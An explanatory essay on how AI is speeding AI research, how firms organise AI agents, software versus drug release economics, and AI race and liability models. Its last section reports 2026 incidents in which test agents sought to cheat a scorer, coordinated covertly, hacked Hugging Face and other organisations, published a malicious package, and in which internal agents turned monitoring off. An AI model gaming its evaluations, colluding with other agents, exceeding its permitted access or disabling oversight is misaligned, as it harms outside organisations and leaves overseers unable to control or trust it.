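A reader of Kwa's post explained why the amount of code can grow much faster than the number of research results. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and every result needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. If coding became instant, the researcher could produce twice as many results, which would need only twice as much code. On these assumptions, 45 times as much code means at least 22 times as much code per result. Some of the extra code may be waste, and some may be tests and experiments that nobody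 would have bothered with before. A comment on the post describes a team that can now try more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as it used to.

OpenAI's data fit this explanation. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company also had far more computing power than a year earlier. Very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and about agents' poor research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI asked about, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

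### METR's estimate and Google DeepMind's

The best outside evidence on the pace of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a blog post about the assessment, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free tokens but no payment.

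METR measured progress with an index that combines many benchmark scores. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had become about twice as fast, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

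METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress doubled in speed, other causes alone would have made it 1.2 times as fast. This attribution is much less certain than the acceleration itself, because METR had no comparable company without AI assistance to study. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check it.

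Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public record alone suggests less acceleration because it leaves out Anthropic's unreleased models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. A few months of data are a poor basis for that forecast, since the remaining tasks are probably harder.

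Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A few days later Anthropic said that it had, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

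In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing and organisational investment. In a late November interview, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

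The October report deserves more weight than the interview because it gives measurements. It also conflicts less with Anthropic's figures than it appears to, since a model can write 90% of a company's code while people direct nearly all of that work. The two companies may differ in how far they have let agents take over research. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, would fit that explanation.

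Tests of open-ended research give more modest results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an August study, tentatively found that the best agents still have difficulty with such work. Stewart reports that models could not yet automate AI research on Epoch AI's InnovationEval, a benchmark of that ability. A developer can complete well-specified tasks twice as fast and still depend on people to choose them.

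### Why firms exist

If instances can do much of a firm's work, the firm's purpose is not obvious. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase raised a similar question about why companies employ people when they could buy each piece of work on the market. He answered that using the market costs money, because a buyer has to find a supplier, agree a price and write a contract. An employment contract replaces many such negotiations with one. Managing employees also costs money, so a firm grows until organising one more task costs as much as buying it from outside.

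Suppose a task costs $100 wherever it is done, plus $20 to arrange on the market or $15 to manage inside the firm. The firm does it itself. If AI agents cut the market cost to $5 and the management cost to $10, the firm buys it instead. If the market cost is $5 but the management cost falls to $2, the firm keeps the task. Coase noticed the same ambiguity with the telephone, which lowered both costs. AI could make firms larger or smaller, depending on which cost ends up lower.

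Luis Garicano explained the shape of firms in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). Learning to solve rare problems is expensive, and most workers would seldom use the knowledge. Firms therefore teach most workers to handle common problems and pass the rest up to a few experts, who spend all their time on hard ones. If each worker meets one problem an hour and solves a share z of them, and an expert needs h hours to help with each of the others, one expert can support

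n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers. With z at 80% and h at a quarter of an hour, n is 20.

Copying removes Garicano's original reason for a hierarchy, because every instance of a model has the expert's knowledge at no extra training cost. Differences in running costs provide another reason. In the earlier programming example, a task cost $0.17 on DeepSeek V4 Pro and $11.50 on Claude Fable 5.2. If V4 Pro could solve 80% of a firm's tasks and pass the rest to Fable 5.2, the average cost would be $0.17 + 0.2 × $11.50 = $2.47, about a fifth of the cost of using Fable 5.2 for everything. The saving depends on V4 Pro correctly identifying the tasks it cannot do.

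Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs added AI to Garicano's framework in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). In their model, computation can supply any number of problem solvers, all with the same level of knowledge. If that level is basic, AI takes over routine work and people move to harder problems. Firms become smaller, because the best workers leave routine work and those who remain need help more often. If the level is advanced, AI takes over the expert's role, people move into routine work with AI's help, and firms become larger. AI that can work alone mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only advise mainly benefits the least knowledgeable, as it did among the support agents whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. Total output is lower when AI can only advise than when it can work alone.

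OpenAI shows signs of both cases. Its agents write routine code, as basic AI would, but they also answer questions that used to go to experts. Several teams had held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined. People remain at the top of the hierarchy, where they set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

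### How many instances one person can supervise

Garicano's formula assumes that workers know when they need help. An AI agent often fails to detect this, so its supervisor also has to look for mistakes in work that the agent marks as finished. The table shows how many instances one person can supervise if each instance completes one task an hour and each task it escalates takes 20 minutes of a person's time.

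| What the person does | Instances pass up 10% of tasks | Instances pass up 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Handles only the tasks passed up | 30 | 60 |
| Also checks every other task for five minutes | 9 | 10 |
| Checks one in ten of the others, after another instance has checked them all | 24 | 40 |

In the second row, halving the number of difficult tasks barely raises the limit, because checking finished work takes most of the supervisor's time. Better models raise the limit substantially only if they also make people willing to check less. The third row may be too optimistic, because a second instance of the same model is likely to miss the same faults as the first.

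On average, OpenAI's researchers are still below even the second row. The running time of 5.7 workdays equals about six agents working through an eight-hour day, or two running day and night. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents.

The limit also determines whether firms can remove layers of management. Banerjee and colleagues prove that AI can flatten a hierarchy if the firm can remove a layer without raising its costs, including the cost of risk. Suppose a firm has 125 instances and three layers of managers, each directing five people or instances. With two layers, each manager would have to direct about 11 on average, because 11 × 11 is close to 125. Managers can direct that many if the firm lets instances do the first check, but fall just short if it checks every task.

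### One giant firm or many tiny ones

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that such firms will be very large. A human company cannot duplicate its best manager, loses knowledge when people leave, and distorts information as it passes between layers of management. Patel imagines a company in which copies of one model fill every role and a central copy learns from what all the others see and do. The copies could coordinate far more easily than people, so by Coase's reasoning the firm would grow. Patel does not expect a single firm to take over the whole economy, because even a very capable planner needs profits and losses to learn whether its plans are good.

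*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak, Manning and colleagues, 2025) considers the other cost, of using markets. Agents can search for suppliers, compare offers, negotiate and write contracts for almost nothing. The paper is mainly about agents that act for consumers, but taken to the extreme, its logic leads to very small firms. One person could rent programming, accounting and sales by the hour and employ nobody. The paper also warns of congestion. If sending an offer costs nothing, every supplier may receive thousands, and sorting through them becomes a new cost of using the market.

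Anthropic fits parts of both predictions. Stewart reports annualised revenue of $65 billion for October, which would correspond to only about 4,600 employees at May's revenue per employee. The company is therefore large by revenue but fairly small by headcount, and it rents much of its computing from other firms.

Patel's firm also needs instances that learn on the job and share what they learn, which current models mostly cannot do. All copies start with what the model learned in training, but a released model's weights stay fixed while it works. If one instance discovers something useful, the others do not learn it unless the developer retrains the model or the instance leaves notes for them to read.

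Very small firms have a different problem. They buy labour from companies that could use it themselves, sooner and more cheaply. Competition between sellers keeps this disadvantage small for routine work. But if only the newest model can do a job, its developer could use the model to do that job instead of renting it out.

### GitHub's rewrite

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub, the Microsoft-owned code host, rebuilt the program behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, as more than 800,000 lines of Rust code. One engineer drove most of the work, with a team in support. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

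If that team had been eight people costing $200,000 a year each, 18 months of their work would have cost $2.4 million. The engineer's time at the same rate adds about $58,000 to the AI bill, for a total of $178,000, or 7% of the $2.4 million. Including the supporting team's time would raise that share, but the saving would probably still be large.

Reading the 800,000 lines of new code once, at 500 lines an hour, would take 1,600 hours. That is more than twice the working hours in three and a half months, so the engineer could not have checked it all by reading. A rewrite is unusually easy to check in other ways, because tests can compare it with the old program, which already does what the new one should. A new product has no earlier version to compare with, so the same engineer probably could not direct that much new code as safely.

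The project happened inside a large firm, which makes it weaker evidence for tiny firms than it first appears. The engineer had access to the old code, colleagues who understood it and the authority to replace a product that customers were using. An outsider renting the same agents would have had to negotiate for all three. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge is local and hard to write down. Agents can learn some of it from a firm's internal records, which may be why OpenAI's agents are so good at fixing its own research systems. But a firm has good reasons not to open those records to every contractor, however cheap the contractor's agents are.

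Mistakes also do more damage when many pieces of work depend on one another. In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work built on it, and it revised fourteen others. Readers could find those errors because the arguments were public, but usually only a firm's own staff can check its internal work.

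Someone also has to answer for the result. A firm can dismiss an employee or sue a contractor, but it can do neither to a model instance. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude found the fault in a data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer may decide in only a minute, but the approval adds little protection if nobody has time to understand the repair.

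## Software and medicines: release before testing or after it

A software company can sell a program with known faults and fix them later. In the United States, a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until trials have shown that it is safe and effective. Both products are expensive to create and cheap to copy, so cost alone does not explain why the rules are so different.

### Why a larger market favours earlier release

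In *Sell First, Fix Later* (2003, revised 2006), Arora, Caulkins and Telang set out the economic case for releasing software early. They argue that a repair, usually called a patch, has the same pattern of costs as the program itself, because programmers write it once and the vendor can then copy it to every customer for almost nothing.

Suppose that releasing a program a month early is worth $10 to each customer but leaves in faults that cost each customer $4 before a patch arrives. Fixing those faults after release costs the vendor $3 million more than fixing them before. The net gain is $6 a customer, so early release is worthwhile with more than 500,000 customers. If the product were a washing machine, a technician would have to visit each one to fix it. At $7 a visit, early release would lose $1 on every machine, however many the company sold. In Arora and colleagues' model, too, market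 size affects the quality of software at release but not that of physical goods.

"Sell First, Fix Later" finds that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The monopolist's high price keeps its market small, which makes early release less worthwhile. For example, if 800,000 people would use the program at a price near zero but only 400,000 buy it at the monopolist's price, early release may be worthwhile for the larger group but not for the smaller one. In a version of the model with two rival vendors, the one whose product is worth more to customers always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but it also spends more on patches.

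The abstract of the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* does not mention harm to people who never bought the software, and counting that harm could reverse the result. If each faulty copy in the example also costs outsiders $8, early release causes a net loss of $2 a copy before the vendor pays for the patch, so it is not justified at any market size. A vendor with a million customers would still release early, because neither it nor its customers pay the $8.

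A larger market can also make faults more harmful. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2005) point out that hackers have more reason to look for weaknesses in a widely used program. The $4 and the $8 would then both rise with the number of customers, while the cost of the patch per customer would fall.

### What users contribute and what they pay

Early release also turns customers into testers. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, assume that people find new faults at a rate proportional to the number still hidden:

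faults found per month = θ × faults not yet found

Before release, θ depends on the company's own testers. After release, it equals the number of users who send error reports multiplied by what each of them adds to θ. Suppose θ is 0.1 for the company's testers, half of users send reports, and each of those adds one millionth. Then 200,000 users find faults as fast as the testers do, and two million find them ten times as fast. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day in 2010.

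During this testing, users lose work and are exposed to attacks, and the vendor loses some of their goodwill. August and Niculescu find that a higher rate of error reporting can even make it better to delay release. Reports are also much better at revealing crashes than security flaws, since a flaw may cause no visible trouble until an attacker uses it.

Releasing a patch does not get it installed everywhere. Microsoft released a patch for a critical Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. Two months later, according to August, Dao and Kim, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to hit more than 200,000 unpatched computers in over 150 countries. Copying the patch cost almost nothing, but each organisation had to find time to apply it and check that it did not break anything else.

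This problem is getting worse. According to Verizon data cited in *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026), organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws that attackers were already exploiting in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The number of repairs needed grew by 78%, though organisations did not become slower at each repair they completed. Sistany argues that AI has made flaws cheap to find, while much of the cost of fixing them lies in checking for side effects, adapting the patch to older versions and waiting for customers to upgrade. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the decline, because nobody has published a full breakdown of repair costs.

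### The CrowdStrike update

The security company CrowdStrike sells software that runs deep inside Windows, and often sends that software small files describing new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes the file reached about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, as estimated in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

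CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between files of this type, which could refer to 21 pieces of information about a computer's activity, and the program, which supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never read it. The July file required a specific value there, so the program tried to read information that did not exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because it was also designed for 21 pieces, and the test cases had all accepted any value in the 21st position.

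Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but those that had crashed could not simply download a correction. Somebody had to start each one in safe mode and delete the file, according to GeekWire. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* adds that staff had to do this by hand unless their organisation could automate it. At 15 minutes a machine, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours. About 99% of the Windows machines running the software were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

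The interruption to business cost far more than that labour. Gizmodo gives an estimated cost of $5.4 billion to the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, partly offset by $50 million saved on fuel. A lawyer for CrowdStrike replied that the company's liability should be less than $10 million, according to the Associated Press's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024).

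The CrowdStrike outage also affected people who had never dealt with the company. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found disruptions to nearly 1,100 online services at 759 American hospitals. More than half of the services were non-clinical or impossible to classify, and the study measured network connections instead of patients' health, so it does not show how many patients were harmed.

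Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, beginning with its own computers. It sent the small files to everyone at once, presumably because a delay would leave customers open to new attacks. It introduced stages for these files after the outage. If the first stage had covered 1% of the affected machines, the fault would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Testing on a single computer might have been enough to reveal it. *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (Reuters, 2025) reports that a Georgia judge let Delta try to prove gross negligence, citing its claim that CrowdStrike had not tested the update on even one computer before release.

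### What a new medicine costs to develop

Published estimates of the cost of developing a new drug differ more than tenfold. *Mean Cost of Bringing New Drug to U.S. Market Is $879.3 Million* (Solomon, 2024) reports on a study by Aylin Sertkaya and colleagues. BioPharma Dive describes another study, led by Olivier Wouters, and IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, compares these academic figures with industry ones.

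| Estimate | Cost per drug | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sertkaya, direct spending | $173 million | Average spending on one drug, without failures |
| Sertkaya, full cost | $879 million | Adds failed drugs and the cost of capital |
| Wouters | $985 million (median), $1.3 billion (mean) | 63 drugs with public data, including failures and capital |
| Tufts | $2.6 billion | Development before approval, from drugmakers' confidential data |
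| Deloitte, 2025 | $2.67 billion | Average per product in a group of late-stage drugs |

Most of the gap between the first two rows comes from the same accounting choice that determined whether GPT-5 had earned back its cost. If each development programme costs $100 million and one in five succeeds, each success has to pay for $500 million of work. The cost of capital adds more, because the money could have earned a return elsewhere. At 10% a year, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as $259 million.

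The remaining differences come largely from which drugs and companies each study includes. Wouters's public data came mainly from smaller firms. Cancer and immune-system drugs in that study had a median cost of $2.8 billion, so a sample with more of them would give a higher figure. IntuitionLabs gives the study's overall median as $1.14 billion, not $985 million. Deloitte's figure covers products that companies expect to launch, so it is a poor guide to the cost of an approved drug. A range of roughly $0.9 billion to $2.6 billion for an average approved drug seems reasonable. Wouters's estimates are towards the lower end and use public data that outsiders can check.

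### Sofosbuvir with and without competition

Sofosbuvir, from the American company Gilead, cures most people of hepatitis C in about 12 weeks. A course cost $84,000 in the United States but less than $150 to make, according to Scientific American's *The Quest*. The Senate Finance Committee (2015) examined Gilead's internal documents and found that, at one stage of planning, the company's main pricing considerations included the cost of existing treatments and expected competition, but not the cost of making the tablets.

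Where generic manufacturers could sell copies, the price fell to a tiny fraction of Gilead's. *Potential for generic prices for 12 weeks sofosbuvir treatment* (Collins, 2015) reports generic prices below $1,000, compared with $50,000 to $84,000 in rich countries. By 2017, the health magazine POZ was reporting the following prices for sofosbuvir together with a second drug, daclatasvir.

| Country | Price of a 12-week course |
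|---|---|
| United States | $142,710 |
| France | $50,059 |
| Brazil | $29,361 |
| Egypt | $174 |
| India | $108 |
| *Estimated cost of making a generic version* | *$47* |

The Indian price was a little over twice the production cost, and the American price was about 3,000 times that cost. Generic competition had earlier cut the price of HIV treatment from more than $10,000 a year to less than $100.

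A company that spent the average $879 million to develop a drug would recover that cost from about 10,500 patients at a price of $84,000 and a production cost of $150, before discounts and marketing. At the Indian margin of $61, it would need more than 14 million patients. Generic makers can accept that margin because they did not pay for the research, just as other hosts of DeepSeek's models did not pay for the training. Requiring trials before sale raises the amount somebody has to recover, and so increases the need for patents or other protection from copying.

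### Peltzman's case against the 1962 law

American law already required drug companies to show that a medicine was safe, and the Drug Amendments of 1962 required them to prove that it was effective as well. Congress passed the amendments after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. The effectiveness requirement was an odd response, since the problem with thalidomide was that it was dangerous.

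In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) argued that the amendments did more harm than good. They were meant to save patients from wasting money on useless drugs, but they also made new drugs more expensive to develop, and companies introduced fewer of them. By his count, reproduced in lecture notes from Stanford University, an average of 42 drugs based on new chemicals were introduced each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He estimated that the benefits patients lost greatly exceeded the waste they avoided, and that the net effect was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

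It is hard to know how much of this fall the law caused. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries by the early 1960s, and thalidomide could have made companies and doctors more cautious even without new rules. A simple count before and after 1962 cannot separate these causes, but a comparison with Britain helps because companies there drew on the same science under different rules.

The benefit is also hard to measure. Peltzman used consumer surplus, the amount by which a drug's value to buyers exceeds its price, which economists usually estimate from what people buy. But if patients and doctors cannot tell whether a drug works, which is a large part of the reason for requiring proof, their purchases may be a poor measure of its real value. Peltzman partly met this objection by also using experts' evaluations of drugs.

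Peltzman found that the share of useless drugs among new ones did not fall after 1962, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine. If his measure of usefulness was sound, this is a good reply to anyone who defends the law by saying that the missing drugs were mostly useless.

Later evidence supports part of Peltzman's argument. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. But manufacturers had tested those vaccines on tens of thousands of people before regulators authorised them, so the finding is stronger evidence for faster trials and reviews than for selling untested medicines. Peltzman's lasting contribution is to count the people who suffer while they wait for a useful drug. Regulators easily overlook them because nobody can say which patients the drug would have saved.

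### Vioxx

Approval before sale does not catch every serious fault. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after about five years on sale. PBS (2004) reports that Merck had been running a three-year trial to see whether Vioxx prevented colon growths from returning. After 18 months of treatment, patients taking Vioxx had a greater risk of heart attack than those taking a placebo.

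A medical journal had reported a possible cardiovascular risk in 2001, and Merck added the finding to Vioxx's label in April 2002. David Graham, a safety researcher at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American medicines, compared patients on Vioxx with patients on its main competitor. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004), he said the risk of heart attack and sudden death was 1.5 times as high on low doses of Vioxx and 3.7 times as high on high doses. He told the Senate that his report's estimate of nearly 28,000 excess cases was extremely conservative and that Merck's own trials implied more.

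An FDA official explained the delay by saying that heart attacks are very common anyway, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. Suppose 1% of a group of patients would normally have a heart attack each year and a drug raises this to 1.5%. In a six-month trial with 1,000 people on the drug and 1,000 on a placebo, the expected numbers of heart attacks would be 7.5 and 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a one-year trial ten times as large, they would be 150 and 100, which would be hard to explain by chance. If a million people took the drug, it would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks a year, but each patient's doctor would see only an ordinary heart attack.

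Selling Vioxx without trials would not have revealed the danger any sooner. Five years of widespread use produced suspicion and disagreement, while a placebo-controlled trial showed the danger after 18 months of treatment. The case therefore supports larger and longer trials, including trials that continue after approval. Requiring such trials before sale, however, would raise development costs and delay useful drugs.

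### When each rule works

Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year if it is safe, but would kill 5,000 people before anyone noticed if it is harmful. A one-year trial would reveal which. If p is the chance that the drug is harmful, the trial prevents 5,000p deaths on average, and the delay costs 1,000(1 − p) lives. The trial is worth running if

5,000p > 1,000(1 − p)

or whenever p is above about 17%. If the trial would detect only half of harmful drugs, it is worth the delay only when p is above 29%. A deadlier disease also raises the threshold, because waiting costs more.

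The figure of 5,000 deaths depends on how long the fault stays hidden. CrowdStrike's fault was apparent within minutes, so a staged release would have contained it with little damage. Staging would have helped much less with Vioxx, because extra heart attacks among the first patients would have looked like ordinary ones. Staged release with quick correction suits harm that is obvious and repairable, but a trial with a comparison group is needed when harm is permanent and easy to mistake for bad luck, as is most of the harm a medicine can do.

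Vendors also need a reason to prevent harm. Spier (2024) explains that well-informed customers would pay more for safer products and could use contracts to divide the risk. The case for making manufacturers liable therefore depends on markets and contracts failing. Stranded passengers, for example, cannot negotiate with a software company as their airline can. If CrowdStrike's liability to Delta is under $10 million for a loss of $500 million, CrowdStrike pays less than 2% of the damage and has too little reason to test. A vendor that runs the program for its customers bears more of the cost of its defects, as *Patching the Cloud* notes, but passengers and patients would still be outside the contract.

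European law is starting to put more of this responsibility on software makers. According to Sistany, since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required them to give an early warning within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Under this rule, a company that finds a serious flaw and ships the product anyway does not have to report it until somebody exploits it. The Act's duties to repair flaws begin in December 2027.

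Releasing first also depends on being able to withdraw a product after release. Merck could stop selling Vioxx at once, and patients would soon run out of tablets, but that did not help those who had already had heart attacks. A software vendor may need millions of customers to act before a fault is gone. A vendor that runs the program on its own servers can replace every copy itself. An AI developer that keeps its weights private can do the same, but nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded.

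## The 2026 security incidents and the incentive to deploy early

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some had tasks that were accidentally impossible and began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

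Anthropic then searched its own records and, on 30 July, disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. It later found a fourth case, from January. Each time, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose.

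Anthropic first said that Claude had attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, and now thinks the models discounted strong evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that the models had coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they did.

None of these incidents involved a commercial customer, so they do not show that a rush to sell caused any harm. They are also poor evidence about how a support or programming agent behaves, because the agents were told to attack computers and Anthropic's models ran without the safeguards that come with its products. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But the incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before its developer sells it, so a later release date would not have prevented them. Anthropic's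 audits had also given no warning of a problem this severe, which casts doubt on the checks that precede a release.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from these practices. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and the attorney general counted the attack among 80 known incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that every major developer faces the same problem, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

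One part of the complaint is more relevant to commercial use because it concerns agents at work. It cites OpenAI's October report that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

### The cost of waiting three months

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer has finished a model and is deciding whether to test it for another three months. The delay would cost the developer $1.5 billion in profit and users $1 billion in benefits. It would also cut the chance of a $100 billion accident by three percentage points, which would save $3 billion on average. The developer would bear a fifth of the cost of an accident, and others would bear the rest.

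| Effect of waiting, $ billion | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Lost profit | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Lost benefits to users | 0 | −1.0 |
| Harm avoided on average | +0.6 | +3.0 |
| **Total** | **−0.9** | **+0.5** |

Society gains by waiting, but the developer does better by releasing the model at once. Even a developer that knows and cares about the danger will still release early if its calculation leaves out the $2.4 billion of average harm that would fall on others.

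The result depends heavily on how much the extra testing reduces the risk. If it cuts the chance of an accident by less than 2.5 percentage points, immediate release is best for society as well as the developer. If it cuts the chance by more than 7.5 points, even a developer that bears only a fifth of the harm will wait. The developer's interests conflict with society's only between those figures, and nobody can yet measure the effect of three months of testing that precisely. Early release is also best for society if users would lose more than $1.5 billion by waiting, or if the accident would cost less than about $83 billion. The developer waits voluntarily if it bears more than half the harm.

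The assumed loss of profit is realistic for a leading model. GPT-5 earned an estimated gross profit of $1.8 billion in the four months before OpenAI replaced it, and a three-month delay could have eliminated most of that time on sale. Much of the loss comes from rivals continuing to release models on schedule. If every developer waited three months, most sales would happen later instead of being lost. If this reduced the lost profit to $0.5 billion, the developer in the example would gain $0.1 billion by waiting.

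When sales move to a rival, society also loses less than the developer does, because the rival earns the profit and customers still get a model. This strengthens the case for waiting only if the rival's model is safer, because one developer's delay does little to reduce the risk if customers switch to a model that is just as dangerous.

### Rivals who do not wait

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of an AI race between rival teams in 2016. In the model, a team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster for everyone.

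A simple example has the same structure. Two equally able developers compete for a $10 billion prize. A careful winner causes no accident, while a careless winner has a 10% chance of causing one that costs each developer $20 billion. If both are careful, each wins half the time and expects $5 billion. If only one is careless, it wins 80% of the time and expects $8 billion in prize money minus $1.6 billion in accident losses, or $6.4 billion, while its careful rival expects $0.4 billion. If both are careless, each expects $3 billion. Each does better by being careless whatever the other does, so both are careless and each expects $3 billion instead of $5 billion.

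In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, adding teams can make a disaster more likely. Better information about rivals' progress can also raise the risk, because teams that know they are nearly level have the most to gain from taking risks.

Developers may therefore move too fast both because they bear only part of the harm and because they want to beat each other. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these two causes. Gan models three developers moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. When they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing they use for research would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario, so they are not forecasts.

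Gan attributes the gap in risk between racing and the common limit to two causes, the contest between developers and each developer's failure to count the full danger. The contest accounts for 65% of the gap when the racing risk is 75% and 44% when it is 25%, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. These averages imply that making every developer count the full danger would by itself close roughly 60% of the gap in the first case and 80% in the second, so liability could achieve a lot even if the contest continued. Raising the share of computing that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25% achieves less in this model, lowering the 75% risk only to 54%.

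Gan also finds that when one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule. Anthropic seems to take a similar view of its own position. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic declines to slow development alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it does not develop AI that can improve itself.

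### Adopting a technology before its harms are known

Customers face a similar decision about how fast to adopt AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that speeds up growth but may cause a disaster. If it does, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Each month without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so in the model it is best to adopt slowly at first and faster later.

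For example, suppose an industry would gain $1 billion a month from adopting AI, and the chance of a disaster this month is 1%. If a disaster happens, the industry has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back and suffering $300 billion of damage. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.5 × $300 billion, or $1.5 billion. This is more than the $1 billion gain, so the industry should wait until the monthly chance of a disaster falls below about 0.67%. Firms that bear only a fifth of the damage expect to lose $0.3 billion, so they adopt at once.

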